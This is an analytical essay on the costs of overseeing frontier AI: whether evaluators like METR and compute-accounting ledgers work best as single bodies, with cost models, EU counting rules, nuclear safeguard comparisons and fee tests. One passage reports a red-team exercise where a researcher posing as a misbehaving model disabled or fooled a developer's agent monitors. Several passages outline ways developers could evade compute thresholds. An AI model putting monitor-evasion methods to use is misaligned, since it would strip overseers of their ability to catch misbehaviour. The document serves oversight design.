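METR spent $8.2 million in 2024 and took in $13.6 million, according to its tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Pay accounted for about half of the spending. A 2025 job advertisement, METR's *Operations Lead*, described a team of about 25 people. By November 2026, METR's website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, not counting its leaders and policy staff.

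METR's costs per person have probably risen too. Its highest-paid employee received about $244,000 in 2024. In early 2026, its job listing *Member of Technical Staff Research* offered researchers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and more for exceptional candidates.

An examiner's budget doesn't show how much of its spending is a joint cost, because a researcher's salary is the same whether or not the work can be shared between developers. When a METR researcher writes a hacking task, METR can use it on every developer, but the time the same researcher spends reading Google's monitoring logs only helps to evaluate Google. To find out whether merging with another examiner would save money, an examiner would have to record how its staff spend their time.

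Stein and colleagues used nine other auditing regimes, including those for aircraft and medical software, to estimate roughly how many employees public bodies would need to audit advanced AI. A jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds, they concluded. At METR's advertised salaries, 200 researchers would cost $50 million to $90 million a year in base pay alone. An operation of that size could spend generously on tests and still spend most of its money on staff.

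### A worked example with one examiner or two

Suppose that a body examining n developers spends, in millions of dollars a year:

C(n) = 20 + 2n + 0.5n²

These numbers are illustrative. The 20 covers everything the body pays for once: 15 for a library of tests, with its ranges and baselines, and 5 for management, offices and secure computers. That total is more than twice METR's whole budget for 2024, so it assumes a more ambitious examiner than METR. The 2n is the direct cost of working with n developers, at 2 each, which is roughly a year's base pay for six METR researchers. The last term is the cost of scarce experts and coordination, which grows faster than the number of developers.

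One body examining six developers spends 20 + 12 + 18 = 50. Two bodies examining three developers each spend 30.5 apiece, or 61 in total. Other divisions cost even more, at 62 for a split of four and two, 65 for five and one, and 78 for three bodies with two developers each. On these numbers, examining six developers is a natural monopoly.

With ten developers, one body costs 90 and two bodies with five each cost 85. Splitting the developers into groups of a and b saves ab on the last term, because 0.5(a + b)² exceeds 0.5a² + 0.5b² by that amount, but it adds a second fixed cost of 20. Two groups of three save only 9, which doesn't cover the added fixed cost, while two groups of five save 25. With nine developers, split into four and five, the saving is 20, so one body and two bodies cost the same.

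If both bodies can use the same test library, they pay the 15 once between them, and each pays its own 5. Two bodies examining six developers then spend 15 + 2 × (5 + 6 + 4.5) = 46, which is 4 less than the single body spends. Sharing the library removes the case for one examiner, even though the technology, developers and staff are the same.

| Developers | One body | Two bodies, separate libraries | Two bodies, shared library |
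|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 52 | 37 |
| 6 | 50 | 61 | 46 |
| 8 | 68 | 72 | 57 |
| 10 | 90 | 85 | 70 |

A second body now has to save only 5 to justify itself, so two are cheaper from five developers upwards.

Sharing works because information can be copied. A test range consists mostly of software and settings, so once one examiner has built it, another can have a copy for almost nothing, and the original still works as well as before. Records of how long programmers took to complete a task can be copied in the same way. A water pipe, by contrast, has limited capacity, and adding a second one means digging up the street again. The cost test in the previous section rests on the assumption that each new firm must buy everything it uses. When firms can share a library, only the costs they cannot share count towards the test.

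The test library itself may well be a natural monopoly, since writing the same tests twice is wasteful, setting aside the value of a second opinion. But an organisation can maintain a library without judging anyone, and who should pay for it is a separate question.

The result also depends on the last term, which is open to doubt. If experts are expensive because the whole market is short of them, hiring them through two organisations does not make them cheaper. Splitting a large organisation reduces only the cost of coordinating it. Suppose that half of the last term reflects the shortage and half reflects coordination. For six developers, two bodies with a shared library would then cost 50.5, against 50 for one. If the last term were zero, one body would cost 32, and two would cost 37 with a shared library or 52 without. Sharing the library removes most of a single examiner's cost advantage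 in all these cases, but two bodies are cheaper only if large examiners are hard to run. METR, with a few dozen people, is too small to provide much evidence on whether they are.

### Limits to sharing tests

Some tests lose their value when too many people have them. If the questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model may score well by remembering them, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI's playbook therefore recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. Each additional examiner with a copy of a secret test could leak it. Merging the examiners would not remove the risk, because an examiner that tests a model on the developer's own servers has to send the questions there. A single examiner that reused its questions for six developers would still send them to six companies.

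As a precaution, each examiner can write its own secret tasks and share the rest. In the example, suppose that secret tasks account for 5 of the 15 spent on the library. Two bodies would then share 10 of the 20 in fixed costs and duplicate the other 10. Together they would spend 51 on six developers, against 50 for one body. Two bodies are cheaper only if they can share more than 11 of the fixed costs, so a modest amount of secrecy can make a single examiner cheaper.

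Sharing software carries much less risk than sharing answers, since a developer gains little from knowing how an examiner stores its logs. The risk of sharing network ranges is somewhere in between. A model that had seen a description of the Zero Energy network would find it easier to break in, but an examiner can change the passwords and flaws without rebuilding the whole network.

Tests also go out of date. MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, was useful until about 2024, when the best models' scores stopped rising much. GPQA was very hard for models in early 2024, but they had nearly mastered it about a year later. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the Zero Energy range the first time AISI tested them, though the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. The range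 may still help distinguish between weaker models, but it can no longer measure the limits of the strongest ones.

METR has the same problem. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* explains that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so it has had to build longer ones. By April, its hardest tasks took about 30 hours, and Lee reported that its time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might move an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

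Sharing a test suite saves more when the suite becomes obsolete quickly. A suite that costs $1 million and lasts four years costs $250,000 a year. If it lasts six months, it costs $2 million a year, and every examiner that builds its own has to pay that. Suppose that faster obsolescence doubles the cost of the library in the example from 15 to 30 a year. With ten developers, one body now costs 105, two bodies with separate libraries cost 115, and two with a shared library cost 85. Rapid obsolescence therefore favours a single examiner only if the library isn't shared. If it is shared, two bodies cost 20 less than one, the same difference as before the library's cost doubled.

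The practical difficulty with sharing tests is that they go out of date quickly. The METR employee who estimated the cost of baselines also warned that models could master a test before its makers had finished it. If two examiners spent three months agreeing on what should go into a shared range, they might lose half its useful life. Renewing a test's contents on a schedule can keep it current. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on an Italian website. The newer flaws may simply have been harder, or the model may have met the older ones in training. Either way, whoever runs a shared library of tests has to keep buying new material, so much of the cost recurs.

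Finally, some tests are useful to only one customer. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes firms that check AI products for the businesses using them, such as a driving assistant whose maker worried it would distract the driver. No test for that existed, so the evaluator had to invent one. Fathom found that every engagement in this part of the field starts from scratch. Tests for dangerous abilities are easier to share, because breaking into a company's network is the same task whichever model attempts it. Tests of a developer's internal safeguards are harder to share, because they depend more on the particular developer.

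### Embedded work

Placing examiners inside a developer increases the costs that must be paid again for each company. The six METR employees at Anthropic would cost $1.5 million to $2.7 million a year in base pay at METR's advertised rates, if they worked there full time. Hardly any of what that money pays for could be reused by an examiner at Google.

For example, in an earlier project, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, so current models, whose reasoning they can read, would find this very hard. Any examiner can copy the idea of having a person play the model.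 But the researcher spent those weeks on Anthropic's monitors, and the details are confidential, so METR or anyone else would need about as long to repeat the exercise at OpenAI.

In the worked example, suppose that embedding doubles the direct cost of examining each developer, from 2 to 4. One body examining six developers would then spend 62 instead of 50, and the test library's portion of the total would fall from 30% to 24%. Embedded work therefore raises the proportion of costs that developers cannot share.

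One examiner would still be cheaper than two. Two bodies with separate libraries would spend 73, which is 11 more than a single body, because the extra staff cost the same whoever employs them. The saving from a single body shrinks from 18% of the two bodies' total to 15%. Embedding would favour two bodies only if it also made a large examiner harder to run. That is plausible, since somebody has to supervise six teams in six companies, each of which must keep its secrets from the others. If the last term also doubled, to n², one body would cost 80 and two would cost 82, so the advantage of a single body would almost vanish even if the two bodies did not share a library.

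Embedded examiners who review a company's own tests, like Transluce at OpenAI, may also need to run fewer themselves. But better access has not made outside tests unnecessary. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR used four of its own benchmarks, two made by others and eight open-ended challenges, along with confidential information from the companies. It could reuse most of those benchmarks and challenges on a fifth developer.

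The balance could shift toward joint costs if examiners automate more of the reading. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures where feasible. Writing a program to search millions of agent logs for signs of misbehaviour would be a joint cost, and examiners could copy the program as they have copied Inspect. But developers keep their logs differently, so someone would still have to adapt the program to each company and check what it found.

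## Why counting compute has different economics

METR can evaluate an OpenAI model without knowing anything about Google's. Computing power is harder to count piecemeal, because the aim is to find a total, and several companies may hold the records needed for it. An examiner who has only some of the records will get a number that is too low and may never find out. So one body might count compute more accurately than several, as well as more cheaply.

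### Counting from the model and from the chips

If you know how big a model is and how much data it learned from, you can estimate its training compute C with one formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and D is the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. A model with 390 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (3.9 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

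You can also start from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds and H each chip's peak speed. U is utilisation, the fraction of that speed the chips reach. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If 10,000 H100s run for 100 days at 40% utilisation, they do about 3.4 × 10^25 operations.

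The two results are close because both describe the same imaginary training run. In a real case, comparing them is a useful check. If the chips had done twice as many operations as training the model seemed to require, the extra operations might have gone to failed runs, generating training data or a second, undeclared model.

Neither method is exact. According to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), the multiplier typically falls between 5 and 8, which gives 2.9 to 4.7 × 10^25 operations for this model. The formula suits "dense" models, in which every token passes through every parameter, but many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses how hard it is to estimate compute for complex designs.

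Hardware estimates depend heavily on the assumed speed. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024), which introduced the term "compute accounting", estimates that doing 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second each, those chips would do about 1.6 × 10^26, and 38,000 would be enough. The paper presumably assumes a lower peak speed.

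### The European Commission's counting rules

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations but says little about which operations to include. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) filled much of this gap in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The annex's general rule is that developers should count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities.

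| Developers should count | Developers need not count |
|---|---|
| Compute that directly changes the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming (attacks meant to expose weaknesses) |
| Generating private synthetic data | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training other models whose weights go into the new one | Training a parent model whose outputs the new model learns from |

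If a model generates 100 private samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the developer should count the compute used to generate all 100. Experiments that only taught the researchers something don't count, and neither does training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score another model's answers.

Developers may use any method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. But an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so anyone estimating from chip records has to know which kind the developer used.

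The exemption for parent models probably matters more than the 30% margin. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting the teacher's training too, and praises the Commission's earlier draft for including it. The final version leaves it out. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on a teacher and 8 × 10^24 on a student. The student's count is 8 × 10^24 under the Commission's rules, which is below the European threshold. Under the paper's rule, it is 9.8 × 10^25, about 12 times as high.

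Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that developers aren't discouraged from doing it. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an auditable, itemised report. This requirement seems sensible, since a developer could otherwise call ordinary training "safety work" and leave it out of the count.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission's web page about them, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, says they will guide enforcement. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal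 requests for information on 24 August 2026.

The threshold may change. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. As of October, the Commission had also not asked Europe's standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updates.

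### What an outsider could check

An outsider checking a developer's compute figure needs evidence that the developer did not produce. Cloud companies already have some, because they bill customers for each machine and the time they use it. Heim and colleagues point out that this gives an upper limit on the compute a customer could have used. Other measurements can narrow the estimate. Chips contain counters for the instructions they execute, and a chip's power use shows roughly how heavily it is being used.

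It is harder to tell what the chips were doing. Researchers used data from an MIT computing cluster to train software that could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues think a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Real customers might also disguise their work.

Cloud companies also have conflicts of interest. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

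*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an example of a lie that ordinary records might not expose. A developer with its own data centre reports its chips and hours correctly but claims to spend 80% of its compute on inference (running finished models), when the whole site is working on one training run. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 100 days, the developer would report 6.8 × 10^25 training operations instead of 3.4 × 10^26, which would put the run below California's threshold of 10^26.

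Meters on the chips could catch this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to each chip. The processor would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much compute went into it. An auditor could trace the receipts back to the model's random starting point and add them up. The records would be small, roughly 30 megabytes for a million sources of data. But a developer could cheat by disguising the results of an earlier run as outside data, so the meters would have to log incoming data too.

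Such meters are unlikely to be dependable soon. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, including features built into chips, network traffic monitors, power sensors and whistleblower programmes. They conclude that many of the technologies still need to be built or seriously tested, and that until then cheats could probably get round the technical methods. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but how well they worked would depend on how many people knew about the cheating and how loyal those people were.

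Checks like these also require knowing where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. A registry would be easier to keep for new chips than for old ones, because very few companies make advanced chips and their memory. Of the eight proposals the paper compares, seven include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors and five require reports on how owners use their compute.

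Inspectors could check that the registered chips exist and are doing what their owner claims. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) goes much further. It requires continuous checks at declared sites and would keep chips off whenever inspectors could not rule out banned training. Checking a legal threshold for ordinary safety duties would hardly justify such strict measures, but limiting the pace of AI development by treaty might.

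### One developer, three clouds

Suppose a developer trains one model at three cloud companies and uses 4 × 10^25 operations at each. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is over California's threshold, but each company records only 4 × 10^25. Even if all three reported honestly, a regulator that read their reports one at a time would find nothing wrong.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a developer could split a large run between several small data centres that look innocent. Banks have a similar problem with customers who split a large payment to avoid a reporting limit. Heim and colleagues therefore want cloud companies to record how fast a customer uses compute, as well as the total. A customer that does 4 × 10^25 operations in 30 days is on pace to pass 10^26 in 75 days, which one cloud company could notice by itself.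 But if the developer uses all three clouds at once and spreads that much compute over 90 days at each, it would take 225 days to reach 10^26 at any one of them, and its speed looks much less suspicious.

A ledger is a common record of who used which chips, when and for what. If all three companies report to one ledger, its operator can find the total by adding up their reports. The operator could also catch double counting. Cloud companies rent chips from one another, so the owner and the reseller may both report the same 4 × 10^25 operations. Only someone with both reports and the chips' serial numbers can tell that those operations were performed once.

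A high combined total does not prove that one model passed the threshold, because the developer may have trained three separate models. Somebody would have to ask which it was, but without the total nobody would know to ask. Records of data moving between the clouds could help, but a 390-billion-parameter model takes up only about 780 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which a large customer could probably move without attracting attention.

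One ledger is also cheaper. Suppose a ledger costs $3 million a year to run, plus $1 million for each company that reports to it, mostly for checking the company's records. With nine companies reporting, it costs $12 million. Two complete ledgers would cost $24 million. If two ledgers divided the companies between them, five and four, they would cost $15 million, but neither would contain the total for a developer that used companies from both groups. The cost test for a natural monopoly compares ways of supplying the same thing, and the divided ledgers would not supply the same totals as a single ledger.

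The two ledgers could exchange their records, and copying them would cost very little, as with the test library that evaluators might share. But each ledger would then hold everything, giving thieves two places to steal it from. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies might use privacy-preserving methods to share only what they need to spot a split run. If that worked, it would provide much of the accuracy of a single ledger without anyone holding all the details. The companies would still all need to follow the same rules and identify customers in the same way.

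### The rule, the ledger and the inspectors

The case for a single provider differs for each part of the job. A counting rule is expensive to negotiate but free to copy, so there is little point in paying for several that do the same thing. Governments may still want different rules for different purposes. A single ledger can support these rules if it lists each activity separately, because one user can then include the teacher model's training in the total while another leaves it out.

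The ledger fits the natural monopoly test better than any other part. In the example, its cost is 3 + n for n reporting companies, so one complete ledger is cheaper than two at any size. It is also more accurate. The risk of theft or abuse, which the formula leaves out, is the main thing that could reverse this advantage.

Most of the cost of inspection comes from the visits themselves. Suppose an inspectorate spends $5 million a year on training, equipment and management, plus $50,000 on each visit. One inspectorate making 1,000 visits a year spends $55 million, while two sharing those visits spend $60 million, or 9% more. At 20,000 visits, having two adds only 0.5%. A single inspectorate is still cheaper in this example, but a small gain from local knowledge, shorter journeys or competition could outweigh the difference.

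The number of visits could vary widely with the size of the sites that inspectors have to cover. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. For those above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate was 10,000 to 30,000. Most are not AI sites, so these figures are a better guide to how quickly the task grows as the size threshold falls than to how many inspections would be needed. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute, regulators will have to look at smaller sites. The inspectors' costs would then grow much faster than the ledger's, and the fixed costs of a second inspectorate would matter even less.

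### Giving the ledger to the evaluator

A body that evaluates models could also keep the ledger. In the earlier example, one body examining six developers spent $50 million a year. If the ledger costs $12 million on its own and one organisation can do both jobs for $58 million, combining them saves 50 + 12 − 58 = $4 million. With these illustrative figures, the economies of scope are only about 6% of the cost of two separate bodies.

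The $4 million might come from sharing secure offices, lawyers and managers. Quality could also improve, because if the ledger showed that a developer had finished a huge training run, the evaluators could ask why they had not received a model from it. But a separate ledger-keeper could notify them when such a run finished, without showing them the rest of its records.

However, keeping two sets of secrets in one place creates a security risk. The ledger would show where a developer's chips are, how large its next model is and roughly when it will be finished. An evaluator may know which safeguards fail and how to get past them. A thief with both would know which model was worth stealing, where to look for it and how to misuse it.

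Suppose any such body has a 2% chance each year of a serious breach, whether or not it does both jobs. Combining the jobs is then worthwhile only if losing both sets of secrets together does less than $200 million of extra damage, since 2% of $200 million is $4 million. If holding both sets attracted more attackers and raised the chance to 3%, combining the jobs would lose money once the secrets were worth more than $400 million in total, even if having both gave the thief no extra advantage. Developers that spend billions on training would probably value their secrets at more than that.

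A merged body could afford better security, which might lower the risk. But the Zero Energy tests showed that cheap attacks are becoming more capable. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can centralise information and power, and Casper and colleagues list information security among the drawbacks of detailed reporting. A saving of $4 million is a weak reason to take on these risks, and the same saving is possible without a merged body. In the earlier example, two evaluators with a shared test library spent $46 million on six developers, so adding a separate ledger would also bring the total to $58 million.

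### How nuclear inspectors do it

The closest working comparison is with nuclear material. Governments want to know that nobody is turning fuel for power stations into weapons, so they count it. Inspectors divide each plant into areas, and for each area they compare what should be there with what is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

A large gap may mean theft or poor measurement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant handles 7,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1%, it could be off by 70 kilograms, enough for eight bombs. At such a plant, accounts alone can't distinguish theft from measurement error. The UK government's *Euratom Safeguards Inspections* describes how inspectors at large sites also use cameras, seals and their own measuring equipment.

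In the European Union, both Euratom and the IAEA do this work. Euratom, the EU's nuclear community, has its own inspectors. It says its agreement with the IAEA refers to operating records that allow accounting for "the Community as a whole". So one regional ledger covers all the member states. The IAEA receives reports from Euratom and does its own checks.

At first the two inspectorates overlapped a good deal. The IAEA's *Safeguards in the European Union* explains that IAEA inspectors either watched Euratom's inspectors or joined them in a team, depending on the type of plant. In 1992 the two bodies agreed on a "New Partnership Approach" to save money. They would share equipment and send only one inspector when one was enough for the task. The IAEA kept the right to make its own measurements and reach its own conclusions.

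Brazil and Argentina have a similar arrangement. In 1991 the two countries, which had both run secretive nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency called ABACC, which sends inspectors from each country to check the other's sites. ABACC and the IAEA coordinate their inspections and share some equipment, but their agreement requires each to reach independent conclusions. As rivals, the two countries had reason to watch each other closely, and the IAEA gives other countries some protection in case the two cover for each other.

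The IAEA's whole inspection system is not very expensive. In the early 2020s the agency's regular budget for safeguards was around €150 million a year, and it made about 3,000 inspections and other field checks a year in a system covering more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. That is about €50,000 per check, although the budget also pays for laboratories, satellite images and analysts in Vienna. The number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide might be similar to the number of sites the IAEA covers, but the cost per visit could be very different.

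These arrangements suggest that two bodies can share much of the cost of collecting evidence while judging it separately. They are weaker evidence for having only one ledger, since Euratom and the IAEA both keep accounts. The IAEA can compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports because it receives reports from both, much as a single ledger could add up the figures from three cloud providers. Euratom's ledger duplicates some of this work, and its members have been willing to pay for that.

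Compute is easier to account for than plutonium in some ways and harder in others. Chips can have serial numbers, unlike plutonium dissolved in a tank. But there are millions of chips, and the same chip can serve customers one day and train a banned model the next. Plutonium can still be identified when an inspector arrives, and traces of enriched uranium can remain on a wall for years. A finished training run leaves behind a file of parameters and whatever logs the developer chose to keep. An inspector who arrives a month later can count the chips but may not be able to tell what they did, so someone has to record the work as it happens.

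The compute needed for a dangerous model will also probably fall over time, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite surveillance can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts if their owners aren't hiding them, but might miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s at a site of that size would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in a little under ten months. Someone could therefore pass the threshold at a site barely large enough to detect, and the ledger would contain no record of it if the chips had never entered the registry.

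## Who pays the joint costs, and can a rival enter?

Even when a single provider is the cheapest way to do a job, it can lose its customers to a rival, or keep them without any legal protection. The outcome depends on how the provider divides its joint costs among its customers and how much money a rival would lose by entering and failing. A government that appointed one body to examine AI developers would therefore have to decide what each developer pays and whether to ban competitors.

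### Fees without a cross-subsidy

The illustrative examiner from earlier spends C(n) = 20 + 2n + 0.5n² million dollars a year on n developers. Although the 20 is a joint cost, it is possible to tell when some developers are paying for others. The economist Gerald Faulhaber set out the standard test in a 1975 article, using two kinds of cost:

- The stand-alone cost of a group is the cost of examining that group and nobody else. For one developer it is C(1) = 22.5.
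- The incremental cost of a group is what it adds to the bill when the body already examines everyone else. For the sixth developer it is C(6) − C(5) = 50 − 42.5 = 7.5.

Fees are free of cross-subsidy if every developer, and every group of developers, pays at least its incremental cost and at most its stand-alone cost. Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, uses the stand-alone test to identify who is paying a subsidy and the incremental test to identify who is receiving one (*Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*). When total fees equal total cost, if one group pays more than its stand-alone cost, the remaining developers pay less than their incremental cost, and vice versa. For example, if five developers pay more than the 42.5 it would cost to examine them alone, the sixth pays less than the 7.5 it adds.

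With six developers, an equal fee is 50/6, or 8.33. This is above 7.5 and below 22.5, so no single developer has a complaint. Groups have no complaint either. Two developers together pay 16.67 for something that would cost them 26 alone, and five pay 41.67 instead of 42.5. Faulhaber (2005), in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*, says that people often misunderstand and misapply both tests. If five of the developers each pay at least 7.5, the body can charge the sixth at most 12.5. It would be easy to miss this by checking only individual developers, which would suggest a limit of 22.5.

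### Eight developers and a rival

With eight developers, one body spends 68 and two spend at least 72 between them, so this is still a natural monopoly. The equal fee is now 8.5. A rival could examine six of the eight for 50, or 8.33 each. If it charged them 8.4, each would save 0.1 and the rival would make a profit of 0.4. The other two developers would cost 26 to examine, so their fees would rise from 8.5 to 13. Total spending would rise from 68 to 76, even though every developer that switched would save money.

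Changing the fees would not keep a rival out. No matter how the body divides its cost of 68 among the eight developers, the six that pay the most must pay at least six-eighths of it, or 51, and a rival can examine those six for 50. This happens because the cost per developer is lowest at six. Economists call such a body an unsustainable natural monopoly. Panzar and Willig (1977) showed in *Free Entry and the Sustainability of Natural Monopoly* that a monopoly can be vulnerable in this way even if it is efficient, makes no profit and faces rivals with no new ideas.

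| Developers | One body | Two bodies, cheapest split | Equal fee with one body | Rival's lowest fee for six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | 61 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| 7 | 58.5 | 66.5 | 8.36 | 8.33 |
| 8 | 68 | 72 | 8.50 | 8.33 |
| 9 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 8.72 | 8.33 |
| 10 | 90 | 85 | 9.00 | 8.33 |

All this assumes that the body keeps its fee unchanged while a rival takes its customers. Baseman (1981), in *Open Entry and Cross-Subsidization in Regulated Markets*, considers that implausible. Suppose the body matches the rival's fee of 8.33. It would want to keep six developers, because the sixth adds only 7.5 to its costs, but not a seventh, which adds 8.5. The rival would be left with two developers, who would pay it 16.67 and cost it 26. If it expected this, it would stay out. The danger of entry is greater if a regulator forbids the body to cut its fees, or if the rival signs up six developers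 before the body can respond.

An exclusive mandate, which bans rivals by law, would remove the danger. With eight developers, it could save the extra 8 a year in spending that a successful rival would cause. With six, it would achieve nothing, because no equally efficient rival could undercut the body. With ten, it would waste 5 a year by preventing a cheaper arrangement. In this example, there is a case for a ban only with seven or eight developers, and the dispute over the Bell System showed how hard it is to tell where a real organisation is on such a curve.

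Baseman suggests taxes and subsidies as an alternative to banning entry. For examiners, this might mean that every developer pays a levy of 0.25, whichever examiner it uses, and the money goes to any body that examines all eight. That body would then need only 8.25 in fees from each developer. A rival examining only six couldn't match that fee, because its costs would be 8.33 per developer. Developers would still pay 8.5 each in total, and a better-run organisation could still take over all eight examinations and receive the levy. Somebody would have to administer the scheme, but a mistake about costs would do less harm than under a ban.

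### A protected service and a competitive one

Exclusive mandates cause another problem if the protected body also sells something else. Baseman wrote about AT&T, which had a monopoly on ordinary telephone calls but faced competition in other markets. Regulators often let such a company charge any price in the competitive market that covered its incremental cost there. This seems fair because the competitive service then contributes something to the joint costs.

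In his example, two separate firms could provide two services for 40 each, or 80 in total. A combined firm spends 50 on shared inputs and 20 on each service, or 90 in total, so it should lose to the separate firms. But if the law gives it a monopoly on one service, it can charge 39 for the other, which adds only 20 to its costs. It then undercuts its competitor and recovers the remaining 51 from customers who can't leave. Those customers pay more than their stand-alone cost of 40, but a regulator who checked only incremental cost would not notice.

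The rule can reward waste. Suppose the combined firm's cheapest method costs 8 for shared inputs and 42 for each of two services, for a total of 92. The firm can't compete at a price of 40, because its incremental cost is 42. If it switches to a method that costs 20 for shared inputs and 38 for each service, its total rises to 96, but it passes the test because its incremental cost is now below 40.

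A body with a legal monopoly of the compute ledger could do the same if it also sold evaluations. It could count its lawyers, managers and secure offices as costs of the ledger, which developers would have to pay for, and then sell evaluations cheaply enough to drive out more efficient examiners. A regulator could limit this by comparing the ledger's fees with what a separate ledger would cost. That comparison would be much easier if a separate organisation ran the ledger.

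### Equal, usage-based and Shapley fees

Real developers don't all cost the same to examine, so an equal fee seems less natural for them. Suppose the total cost is still 50, but two of the six developers are large and four are small. Of the 15 spent on the test library, 3 pays for tests that only the large developers' models need. Each large developer accounts for 40% of all model usage and each small one for 5%.

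One way to divide the cost is to use the Shapley value. Suppose the six developers join one at a time, and each pays whatever it adds to the cost, so the first pays for most of the library. A developer's Shapley fee is its average payment across all 720 possible joining orders. In this example, each joint cost is split equally among the developers who need it. All six share the 17 of general fixed costs, at 2.83 each, and each also pays 2 for its direct costs and 3 for its share of the last term, for a total of 7.83. The large developers also split the 3 for the special tests, which brings their fee to 9.33 each.

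| Fee rule | Each large developer | Each small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| By model usage | 20.00 | 2.50 |
| Shapley value | 9.33 | 7.83 |

The equal fee now narrowly fails Faulhaber's test. The four small developers pay 33.33 in total, but a body that examined only them would spend 33 because it would not need the special tests. The small developers are therefore paying a little towards tests that nobody runs on their models.

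Usage-based fees fail by much more. The two large developers pay 40, but their own examiner would cost 26. If they left, the small developers' fees would rise from 2.5 to 8.25. The Shapley fees pass the test for every possible group here, but they don't always. With eight identical developers, the Shapley fee is 8.5, the same equal fee that a rival could undercut.

Charging by use can also discourage testing if developers decide how many runs to buy. To recover $20 million from 10,000 test runs a year, the body would have to add $2,000 to the price of each run, about 12 times the $168 cost of AISI's median GPT-6.2 Astra run. It would make more sense to recover the joint costs through a yearly charge and sell extra runs at cost.

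The Shapley fee is still hard on small developers. Google could easily afford 7.83 million dollars a year, but a start-up might not survive it, and Faulhaber's test ignores ability to pay. Governments have often made a monopoly's larger or richer customers pay for the others, which Richard Posner called taxation by regulation. Joskow describes how US policy from the 1920s kept local telephone charges low and made up the difference with high long-distance prices. This worked while a second long-distance network was very expensive to build. When the cost fell, new companies entered to serve the overcharged customers, which made the arrangement unsustainable.

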